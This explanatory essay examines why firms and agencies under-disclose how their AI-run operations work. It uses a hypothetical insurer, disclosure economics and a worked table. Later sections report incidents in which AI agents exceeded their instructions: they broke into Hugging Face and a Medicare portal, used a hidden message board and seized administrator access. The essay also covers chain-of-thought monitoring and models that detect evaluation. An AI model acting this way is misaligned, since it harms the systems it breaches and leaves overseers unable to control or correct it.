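# Why firms and agencies gain little from making their AI-run operations understandable to outsiders

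## What does it mean for outsiders to understand an AI-run operation?

Firms and public agencies use artificial intelligence to approve loans, settle insurance claims and check who qualifies for a benefit. Such a process is an AI-run operation when AI systems make or prepare most of its decisions. The owner is the firm or agency that runs the systems and gives them their instructions. Outsiders are everyone else with a stake in the operation, including regulators, courts, journalists, researchers, the people affected by the decisions, and the public. Legibility is the degree to which a given audience can find out and understand what the operation does, why, and with what effects. The owner pays for most of it and decides how much to supply, but other people may get much of the benefit, so the economic question is whether the owner supplies enough.

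A hypothetical health insurer has handed its claims to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps without asking a person at each one. One agent reads the claim and the doctor's notes and requests missing papers. Another compares the treatment with the policy and pays or refuses the claim. Others write to patients and handle appeals. The insurer wants to pay the claims that its policies cover, refuse the rest, and keep payouts and handling costs low. When these aims conflict, the agents balance them as the insurer has told them to. No agent has a hidden goal, falsifies a record or deceives its owner, and a manager who asks why the agents refuse a certain kind of claim gets a true answer.

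People outside the company cannot put that question to the agents, and they would not all ask the same one.

| Outsider | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with a refused claim | Why did I get a refusal, and can I overturn it? | The policy clause and medical facts behind the refusal, and the route of appeal |
| The insurance regulator | Do the agents keep to the law and the policies across all patients? | The agents' instructions, test results, and rates of refusal and error by treatment and type of patient |
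| A journalist | Does the insurer know of wrongful refusals and let them stand? | Many individual cases, and internal records of known errors |
| A rival insurer | How does this company handle claims so cheaply? | The design of the agents and the data behind them |
| The public | Should insurers be free to run claims this way? | A short account, from a source people trust, of how often the agents err and at whose expense |

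In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) sort the audiences for information about an AI-run operation by what each can do with it. People subject to a decision can use it to correct a mistake, to improve their real eligibility, or to look more eligible than they are. The public can use it to oversee whoever makes the decisions. Competitors can use it to copy the operation or build something better. These groups overlap because people subject to decisions and competitors are also members of the public, so whatever a journalist prints reaches all of them.

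### Legibility has an audience and a purpose

Calling the insurer's operation legible or illegible therefore makes little sense without adding to whom and for what. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) build a formal theory on this idea in *Transparency as Answerability*. They define a system as transparent to a stakeholder to the degree that its structure can answer that stakeholder's legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from the person's rights, duties and practical responsibilities. They model a decision process as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it, and check whether the part of the network open to someone in a given role is enough to answer that person's question. Their test case was an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before using it.

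Legibility requires that the audience can understand the answer, which the definition by Brännström and colleagues does not. They deliberately leave this out because no teaching skill helps if the system does not contain the answer. A correct answer in statistical notation would satisfy their condition even if the patient who received it still did not understand why she was refused. Legibility is also more neutral than their definition because it does not depend on whether the audience has a right to an answer. An operation can be more or less legible to a rival insurer, which may have no such right. Whether more legibility is good therefore has to be decided separately for each audience.

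Publishing raw data can fail to make an operation easier for outsiders to understand. Suppose the insurer posted a record of every decision, without names. A statistician might discover that refusals cluster in one illness, but the records would not help the patient with her appeal or reveal the instruction that produced the cluster. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), drawing on work about online platforms, distinguishes explaining one decision to one person from exposing biased decisions on a large scale. Exposing bias on that scale takes both bulk access to decisions and close study of the automated and human processes behind them.

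A technical explanation of one model also falls short because it leaves out the rest of the operation. Suppose the insurer publishes a careful account of which features raise a claim's score in its fraud-detection model. Outsiders still would not know what score leads to a refusal, what the agents do with borderline cases, or whether anyone reads the appeals. Brännström and colleagues borrow the term "framing trap" for the mistake of inferring how a whole decision process behaves from the properties of one component. In their example, a job applicant asks why she was rejected. She is asking about the whole hiring process, including its criteria, competitors and decisions, and the algorithm is one part of it.

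They also warn about explanations that software generates after the event. If the insurer's system never records which policy clause a refusal rests on, an explanation tool can still produce a fluent reason, but that reason will be an approximation at best. So legibility depends partly on what the owner chose to record before anyone asked.

Some disclosures are true and complete but unusable. Cofone and Strandburg mention computer code with the sensitive lines removed, which is harmless to publish but which most people can't understand. Judging a system like the insurer's requires knowledge of data science, medicine and insurance, and few outsiders have all three. Even short documents written to inform outsiders can be inadequate. Developers publish "model cards", which describe a model, its uses and its limits, but *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites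 an audit of more than 32,000 of them that found the information often lacking and uneven. The paper also cites research in which dense information about a model overloaded readers without technical training.

Their own survey weakly supports this. Of 250 people who use generative AI, 28% said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of 94 people who build AI products and 49% of 56 people who work on AI policy. The survey asked for opinions about chatbots and similar tools and did not test what anyone understood. The researchers also found the policy respondents mainly through their own contacts and referrals, so I would put little weight on the size of the gap. Its direction is consistent with Smith and colleagues' suggestion that the people who build AI systems have the most say in what gets documented and in what form.

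### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why outsiders cannot see into such systems. Rost builds his own typology on her analysis in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

Deliberate secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A firm or a state withholds information it has, as the insurer does if it declines to publish its agents' instructions. Rost's example is COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its reasoning is simple enough for any reviewer with statistical training to assess, but trade-secret protection prevents them from doing so. Forced disclosure would remove this kind of opacity.

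An AI-run operation can be opaque to outsiders even when its owner hides nothing, because most people cannot read code or judge a statistical test. They need an interpreter, such as an auditor, a specialist reporter or a patients' association with an expert on its staff, and somebody has to pay for that work.

The remaining source is the scale of machine learning and the way it works. A learning system adjusts a great many internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and the result need not resemble any chain of reasons that a person would give. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even skilled people who could in principle understand the machine may fail in practice because it has too many connections to go through.

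Less of the insurer's opacity belongs under this last heading than one might think. Somebody at the company chose the instruction that balances paying fairly against paying little. The company can work out its refusal rate, and the share of refusals overturned on appeal, by counting. Cofone and Strandburg argue in general terms that owners overstate technical opacity, because they pick the type of model, a more explainable one often performs nearly as well, and they can disclose even an inscrutable model's objective, training data and errors. The claim about performance rests on studies they cite and will not hold in every field. Rost describes a harder kind of opacity at the frontier, where models detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and full access to their internals does not solve the problem. The insurer's agents do not do this. Most of what outsiders cannot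 see there is what the company has decided not to show or has not paid anyone to explain.

### What the owner gains and what everyone gains

The private return on legibility is the owner's gains from it minus the owner's losses. If the insurer explains its refusals clearly, it may get fewer angry calls, catch some of its own mistakes and win customers who value openness. But it must pay people to write and check the explanations, and it may face more appeals, closer questions from the regulator and rivals who copy its methods. A public agency sells nothing, so its private return consists of effects on things like its workload, budget and reputation.

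The social return is the total gain to everyone, including the owner, minus the resources used for legibility. Two further ideas explain why it can differ from the private return.

An externality is a benefit or harm to someone other than the party whose choice causes it. When the insurer publishes its error rates, a regulator may learn what to look for at other companies, and patients insured elsewhere get fairer decisions, but the insurer earns nothing from this. If the published rules also show which wording gets a claim paid without a check, some people will use that wording dishonestly, and honest customers will pay higher premiums.

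A transfer is a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another. If a patient reads the true reason her insurer refused her claim, appeals and wins, the insurer loses the amount of the claim and she gains it. The payment itself makes society no richer or poorer, though the hours both sides spend on the appeal are a real loss and the treatment she can now afford may be a real gain. The insurer still loses money, which counts against publishing its reasons for refusing claims.

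The social return to revealing information is the owner's private return plus the net gain to all outsiders. Transfers cancel out because one party's loss is another's gain. An owner that considers only its own return will reveal whatever it gains from revealing. It will withhold information whose release would leave society as a whole worse off, and in that case its interest matches society's. The problem is information whose release would leave the owner worse off but society as a whole better off.

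### Why obedient AI does not settle the matter

That reasoning does not depend on an AI system misbehaving. Much writing on AI risk concerns systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that an operation may pose problems beyond ordinary business ethics even when its agents do as they are told.

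They argue that economies, states and cultures stay roughly in line with what people want partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work, which restrains them even when nobody is steering. Officials use their judgment, soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive. As AI replaces that work, the restraint weakens. Competition drives the replacement, because firms and states that hold back fall behind. Where an institution already has an incentive to do something harmful, AI may follow the incentive more effectively than people did. Institutions can drift away from what people want, they write, while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

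The same argument applies on a smaller scale to the insurer. When clerks handled claims, some of them knew which refusals had weak grounds. Some would have bent the rule for a sick patient, and occasionally one would have talked to a reporter or testified in court. The AI agents always follow an instruction to lean against expensive claims, and they don't resign over it.

Kulveit and colleagues go further and conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the systems it depends on. That argument is theoretical, without measurements behind it, and the insurer example does not rely on it. Insurers had reasons to refuse valid claims long before AI. AI agents also leave fuller written records than clerks ever did, but those records belong to the insurer. Complaints, lawsuits, inspections and elections still restrain companies, but only as well as the people using them understand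 what the company is doing.

### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to test is that firms and agencies do less to make their AI-run operations understandable to outsiders than would be best for society. On this view, they could take further steps that would bring society a net gain, but they don't because they themselves would lose more than they gained. Cofone and Strandburg make a closely related argument. They regard those who make decisions by algorithm as agents of the public, in the economist's sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and argue that such agents can use secrecy to serve themselves. They support this legal argument with examples but do not measure the size of the shortfall.

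Secrecy alone does not prove the claim, because some secrets are worth keeping. The claim could also be true even if disclosure is expensive for the owner, because part of the expense may be a transfer to people the owner should have paid anyway.

Several findings would count against the claim. Customers might treat silence as a bad sign, so owners reveal most of what matters even when no law requires it. Where the law already requires disclosure, patients might appeal no more successfully, regulators might find no more errors, and nobody might switch insurer. The claim depends on outsiders gaining from disclosure, and their gain would then be close to zero. Disclosure might also do more harm than good. Cofone and Strandburg accept that dishonest applicants can exploit a published rule and that exposing trade secrets can discourage investment in better systems. If these losses regularly exceeded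 what patients, regulators and the public gained, the insurer that kept its rules secret would be acting in society's interest.

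## Why do outsiders see less than the owner does?

An insurer that uses AI agents to handle claims has good reason to watch them. An agent that misreads a policy may pay money the insurer does not owe, or refuse a claim that a court later orders the insurer to pay. So the insurer logs what each agent read and decided, tests new versions on old claims, and runs software that flags odd behaviour. It may also buy interpretability tools, which trace how a model's internal numbers lead to its outputs. The insurer pays to understand its agents because it benefits from doing so, but paying does not oblige it to show anyone else the results.

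Companies that develop AI models also pay to monitor how the models reason. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, monitors its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning steps that some models produce before they answer or act. This monitoring is less reliable if a model can change its written reasoning when it knows that someone is watching. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. No current frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI finds this reassuring but concedes that obeying such instructions is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention.

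OpenAI published the test suite and promised to report results in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anyone can run the tests on a model whose reasoning they can read, but when OpenAI withholds a model's raw reasoning, outsiders get a percentage they cannot check.

### The AI answers to the owner, and the owner answers to the public

Cofone and Strandburg treat the owner's relationship with the public as a principal-agent problem, in which the owner acts for a public that cannot fully see what the owner does. They do not treat the AI system as the owner's agent, but their argument extends easily to AI-run operations, where the AI system acts for the owner and the owner acts for the public.

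Cofone and Strandburg argue that private firms such as insurers are agents of the public for certain purposes, because laws on discrimination and consumer protection give them duties to the public. This may seem odd, since a company's managers work for its shareholders, while a government agency exercises power that the law has delegated to it. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties should go, and they leave that debate aside. They think that describing wrongful refusals as an externality misses the fact that the party causing the harm also controls the information about it and can conceal how avoidable it was. This is true whether or not one considers the insurer an agent of the public.

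An owner in this position can neglect quality without anyone noticing. If patients cannot tell how cheaply the insurer could reduce wrongful refusals, the insurer has little reason to spend money on doing so. An owner can also put too much effort into avoiding the mistakes that attract blame. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of officials who worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining people needlessly. At the insurer, a large payment to a fraudster might make the news, while patients who give up after a refusal do not.

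The first link already works at the insurer, since its agents are obedient and truthful. Even if its managers also knew the rate of wrongful refusals for each illness and which instruction caused them, they would have no more reason to tell patients than before, because the company would still bear the cost of disclosure.

Outsiders can see less than the owner does even when the AI doesn't disobey, as in an Amazon case that Cofone and Strandburg retell. The company trained a model to screen job applications using its own past hiring decisions, which favoured men, and the model put women at a disadvantage. Recruiters had previously made such decisions one at a time, but automation moved the discretion to the people who chose the data and the design. Amazon discovered the bias by testing the tool, and Reuters reported it in 2018.

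Better control over AI helps outsiders somewhat. An insurer cannot disclose an error rate it has never measured, and good logs make it cheaper to answer a regulator honestly. An owner that understands its agents will also correct mistakes that cost it money, and some of those corrections will benefit patients. But a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals saves the insurer money, so the insurer has the least reason to correct or mention it.

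### The reasoning that OpenAI kept to itself

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through problems in a long chain of thought. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company announced that it would keep the raw reasoning to itself and show users a summary written by a model.

OpenAI gave safety as one reason for hiding its model's raw reasoning. It hoped to monitor that reasoning in future for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that the model had to express its thoughts freely for this to work, so the company could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. But reasoning without this training may contain things that OpenAI would rather not show. The company also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". It admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and tried to make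 up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the hidden reasoning in its answer.

Developers who built products on o1 through OpenAI's API could not see the reasoning either, although OpenAI charged them for it as output. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected as a developer who needed to know how a model had handled his instructions. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on reasoning it had invested in. OpenAI did not spell this out, but the worry is plausible because a rival could collect worked solutions in bulk and train its own model to imitate them.

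An insurer that rented such a model would be in Willison's position. It would own the claims operation but still be an outsider to part of it, because it would not receive the model's reasoning and so could not pass it on to a patient.

The safety reason has some merit. If everyone could read the raw reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to make it presentable, and monitoring would become less useful to both the public and the company. This is a much weaker argument against showing the reasoning in confidence to a regulator or auditor. The competitive reason is narrower still because it concerns only rivals, yet the same rule also prevents a patient's lawyer from seeing why a model recommended a refusal.

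By 2026 the leading developers were showing their models' raw reasoning to selected outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, began a pilot assessment that February. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version.

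OpenAI still limited what evaluators could pass on. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents and quoted more than 100 raw snippets of their reasoning in its private report to the company. According to a footnote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. Companies can base such claims on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that they take care to keep secret.

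### Hugging Face

That investigation concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents were exceeding their instructions, but people at OpenAI decided whom to tell afterwards.

OpenAI published a timeline in a technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

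So the victim learned of OpenAI's role on the day OpenAI worked it out, and everyone else learned a day later. The earlier history took longer to come out. Around 26 May, an internal team had noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reported this three months later, from the August document. OpenAI had presented some of its findings at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

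OpenAI also let three outside investigators work in its offices for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs would be adequate, and a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the agreement's terms. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

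A month earlier, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, which the company had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and the agreed questions did not cover the model's training. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the investigation had covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". OpenAI's spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent.

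OpenAI first offered the investigators two days and about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. Ajeya Cotra of METR told reporters that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If OpenAI had stopped at its first offer, even independent investigators would have given the public a poorer account.

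METR had entered by invitation and wanted to be invited again. It acknowledged in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from admitting outsiders after future incidents had affected its team's judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the analysis.

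### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the site and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said it had no evidence of access to anyone's personal Medicare information.

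Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which were tabled in the Australian parliament after a senator asked for them. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message on 11 September and confirmed the weakness four days later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about it publicly on 23 September.

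| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

For up to 55 of the 84 days between the access and the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the Australian government. A more alert owner would have shortened only the first period.

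OpenAI said it wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese said it had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The delay may not have broken any law. The Insider's Russian-language article *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays a report by Australia's ABC that government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have breached Australian law. A government taskforce was still examining that question and gaps in the reporting rules.

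Hugging Face heard on the same day, but the Australian government heard only after four weeks. One possible reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the incident and was investigating it, so OpenAI's part would probably have come out anyway. Services Australia had not noticed anything, which made it easier for OpenAI to stay silent about the Medicare case. But OpenAI was also working through a huge backlog of old runs by then, and two incidents are too few to tell whether the delay came from a motive to keep quiet or from a slow process. No outsider found the agent's owner in either case before OpenAI made the connection.

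The documents also show a delay after the information had left the company. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was likely to publish the incident. The agency's security chief replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing would be released without mutual consent. For thirteen days after the email arrived, the timing of public disclosure depended on the government as well as OpenAI.

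### What owners miss themselves

Both incidents also show that an owner can hold the records of an operation without understanding it. OpenAI's internal team saw warning signs in May. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, traced it to a test of the agents' hacking abilities and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and they shut the service down. Even then, OpenAI writes, the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

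The problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises its study of the four developers' internal models and concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

The records are hard to read even for people with full access to them. Most of the transcripts that METR received were very long, often millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the investigators had to give much of the reading to other AI agents. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR spot-checked their work by hand but expects that errors remain.

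An owner decides how much of this work to do, and it has less reason to look for harm that falls on others. When OpenAI missed signals in May and June, part of the harm fell on Hugging Face. If an owner has not looked, a rule requiring it to disclose what it knows will reveal little, and outsiders would need access to the records themselves. Records of the Medicare access were in OpenAI's files for up to eight weeks before the company's review found them. Services Australia had its own logs but learned of the access from an email.

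## How far apart are the firm's gain and society's gain?

Once the insurer has read its own records, it has to decide how much of them to explain to others. It could refuse a patient's claim without giving a reason, name the policy clause behind the refusal, publish its error rates for each illness, or publish how its agents decide claims. Each step brings some gain and some loss. If the gains shrink and the losses grow as the insurer discloses more, it will stop when the next step would bring as much loss as gain.

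Let L be the level of legibility, G(L) the insurer's gains, C(L) its losses and X(L) the net gain to everyone else. A prime marks the change from a small increase in L. The insurer's return, G − C, peaks where G′(L) = C′(L). Society's return, G − C + X, peaks where G′(L) + X′(L) = C′(L). If outsiders would still gain from more legibility at the insurer's peak, X′ is positive there, so more legibility would raise society's return.

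The model assumes that the insurer loses nothing by staying silent, which would be false if customers took silence as a bad sign. When openness does outsiders more harm than good, X′ is negative and the insurer may reveal more than is best for society.

### The insurer's sums

Suppose the insurer is considering whether to publish how its agents decide claims. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

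Preparing the account costs 2 million in staff time, which nobody gets back. Customers who like the openness bring the insurer 1 million of business, which its rivals lose. Rivals copy the insurer's methods, which costs it 4 million. Of that, 3 million goes to the rivals. Nobody receives the other million, which is the value of an improvement the insurer abandons because rivals would copy that too. Patients who discover that the insurer wrongly refused their claims recover 5 million from it.

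Outsiders also gain in ways that leave no one worse off. Doctors and patients' associations find faults in the published rules, so the insurer makes fewer errors and patients avoid delays and wasted effort worth 6 million. Employers, patients and the regulator can also compare insurers better, which is worth another 3 million.

| Effect of publishing (millions, invented) | Insurer | Outsiders | Society |
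|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the account | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Business won from rivals | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Copying by rivals | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Repayments to wrongly refused claimants | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Fewer future errors | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Better comparison of insurers | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Total | −10 | +16 | +6 |

The insurer's column adds up to 1 − 2 − 4 − 5 = −10, so it keeps its rules secret. Society's column adds up to 6 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 6, so society misses a gain of 6 million.

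The insurer's total and society's total are 16 million apart. Benefits that go to others make up 9 million of this, and transfers make up the other 7 million (5 + 3 − 1). Correcting for only one of these would not change the insurer's decision. With every transfer cancelled, the insurer would still lose 3 million. If it were instead paid the full 9 million that outsiders gain from fewer errors and better comparison, it would still lose 1 million.

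Transfers make the insurer resist publication, but they cannot make publication worthwhile for society. Without the outsiders' gain of 9 million, publishing would leave society 3 million worse off, even though patients would get back money the insurer owed them. Many people would still want the insurer to repay them for the sake of fairness, which this sum does not count. The outsiders' gain also depends on their making good use of what they read, and if it fell below 3 million, the insurer would be right not to publish.

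The table leaves out one more transfer. If the agents wrongly refuse fewer claims, the insurer will pay more claims in future. That would raise its loss above 10 million but leave society's total unchanged.

Suppose the insurer instead published only what rivals couldn't copy, and outsiders still gained the full 9 million. Society would gain 7 million, but the insurer would still lose 6 million, mostly in repayments. So the insurer would have reason to keep its rules secret even if it had no competitors.

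### Losses that are someone else's gains

The distinction between real costs and transfers played a large part in a dispute about American securities law. Roberta Romano proposed letting companies choose which state's or country's disclosure rules apply to them. Fox (2001) replied in *The Issuer Choice Debate* that each company would then choose to disclose too little.

Fox divided a company's costs of disclosure into two kinds. Operational costs are the money and staff time that go into producing the information, and society bears these in full. Interfirm costs arise when others use the information against the company. If it reveals that one line of business is unusually profitable, a competitor may enter that line, and a large customer or supplier may bargain harder. The company loses income, but other firms gain some or all of it, so disclosure costs the company more than it costs society.

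Fox also thought that the company captured less than the full benefit, but he set that aside because he believed the difference in costs was enough to prove his case. That difference would not be enough in the invented example, because the insurer's real costs alone exceed its gains. The insurer's largest loss, the 5 million in repayments, also has no counterpart in Fox's account, which covers gains and losses between firms. A company may deserve the profit from a clever method that a rival copies, but the insurer never had a right to keep money it owed on valid claims. Both losses count the same in the model because both are transfers.

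Romano objected that disclosure was as likely to hurt other firms as to help them. Fox replied that it would help at least one firm and hurt none, but he conceded that a major part of his argument would fail if she was right. Guttentag (2004), in *An Argument for Imposing Disclosure Requirements on Public Companies*, agreed that companies ignore effects on their competitors but did not accept that these effects are always positive. In his example, two firms share a secret that lets both charge high prices, and if one has to reveal it, both lose. Similarly, two insurers might know that patients almost never appeal refusals for a certain treatment, and if one published this, both would pay more claims. Guttentag points out that society may gain when such firms lose their market power, so his example does not justify secrecy. Counting only the effects on rival firms can therefore miss the people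 who gain most.

Guttentag also argued that the potential harm from a company's decision depends on the whole gain to others that the company ignores. The company has already counted its own losses, so its decision can go wrong by as much as the gain it left out. Earlier writers instead subtracted the company's losses from other firms' gains. By that method, suppressing the copying in the insurer's case looks harmless, because the insurer loses 4 million and rivals gain only 3 million. But outsiders would gain 16 million from publication, and if publishing had cost the insurer slightly more than it brought in, the insurer would have refused to publish and society would have lost almost all of that gain.

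Copying does some real harm, and Guttentag takes it seriously. He compares secrecy with a patent, since both let a company profit from what it has learned. A company that expects to reveal its methods will expect less profit from developing new ones and may develop fewer. The abandoned improvement in the insurer's table represents this loss. The better products that Cofone and Strandburg think competitors may build would offset some of it. The figure of 1 million is therefore a guess that could be too high or too low, and an insurer that argued from its own accounts would report 4 million.

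### Why one insurer's figures help people judge another

The 3 million for better comparison rests on an idea about financial markets from Admati and Pfleiderer's *Forcing Firms to Talk* (2000). Information about one company often helps people value another, but the company that provides it gets nothing for this. "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else," Pfleiderer said in a Stanford Graduate School of Business press release. For example, when a company sells shares for the first time, investors price it partly by looking at similar companies whose shares already trade, so it is easier to price if those companies have revealed more.

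Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4* models two owners who each want to sell a company to a buyer to whom it is worth more, so both sales would benefit society. Before they know exactly what their companies are worth, the owners decide how accurate a public report to pay for, and more accurate reports cost more. The reports come out, each owner privately learns the true value, and the buyers make offers. Because an owner accepts only an offer above the true value, buyers suspect that a company whose owner accepts is worth less than it seems. They offer less as a result, and some sales that would benefit society fall through. More accurate reports reduce this suspicion and make a sale more likely.

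The values of the two companies are correlated, so buyers can learn something about one company from a report on the other. Each owner pays for accuracy only to the extent that it helps their own sale, so both reports end up less accurate than the two owners would choose if they decided together.

The same thing can happen with claims. Suppose one insurer reports that patients overturn 12% of its refusals for back surgery on appeal. Nobody can tell whether that is a lot. If a second insurer reports 4%, people learn something about both. Insurers see similar patients and doctors and may rent the same AI models, so a fault that one discovers may well exist at another. The first insurer to publish gives everyone a figure for comparison but pays the full cost of publishing it. The benefit to others depends on how similar the insurers' operations are and whether they count refusals in the same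 way. Smith notes that a common reporting language has value that individual firms may not take into account.

Admati and Pfleiderer also found a problem with the simple stopping rule. In their model, a little accuracy barely raises the chance of a sale, while a lot raises it considerably. A small increase in disclosure may therefore not be worth its cost to an owner even though a large one would be, and the owner may choose to reveal almost nothing. A slight change in costs can move a company from one extreme to the other. The same two companies can also settle at either a low or a high level of disclosure, depending on what each expects the other to do. An insurer could be in this position, because patients learn almost nothing from an overall refusal rate. The figures become useful only when they cover each illness, include errors and can be compared with those of other insurers.

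In the model, minimum accuracy standards and subsidies each make society better off only in some cases, so compulsory disclosure is not an obvious remedy. The economists thought a single rule was unlikely to suit all industries and warned that it could be worse than none.

An earlier model, by Fishman and Hagerty (1989), gives the opposite result. Smith explains that in their model investors can study only one company's report, so a better report draws attention away from other companies. Each company ignores this harm to the others and therefore discloses too much. Which model fits depends on whether outsiders are short of information or of time to read it. Reporters and regulators are short of time. But the companies in Fishman and Hagerty's model want investors to look at them closely, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses many claims does not want scrutiny. It might compete for attention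 by reporting its successes and still disclose too little about its error rates.

### What an explanation costs

Explaining the operation is a cost to society as well as to the insurer. People who understand the agents, the medicine and the policies have to write the account, and lawyers will want to check it. If the insurer's fraud-detection model learned a rule from data, the rule isn't written down anywhere, so the insurer has to discover what the model does, for example by running the same claim repeatedly with one fact changed. Then someone has to describe the result in plain words without claiming more than the tests showed.

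The account also goes out of date. If the insurer replaces the model that reads doctors' notes, borderline claims may come out differently even if the written instructions stay the same. Last month's test results are then for a system it no longer uses. Some figures are easier to keep current, such as the share of refusals overturned on appeal, which the insurer can recalculate from its own logs whichever model made the decisions.

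Most estimates of such costs concern the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. According to DataGuidance, a study for the European Commission estimated that compliance costs about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. That implies an average investment of about €176,000, far less than a large insurer is likely to spend on its claims system.

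Most of the €30,000 covers things that have little to do with explaining anything to outsiders, such as training data, human oversight, and making the system accurate and robust. SQ Magazine breaks down a total of €29,277, with €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, €7,764 for human oversight, and €4,390 (15%) for documentation and record-keeping. This is a secondhand breakdown of a forecast, so it can indicate rough proportions at best. The owner would need much of the accuracy work anyway to avoid paying claims it does not owe.

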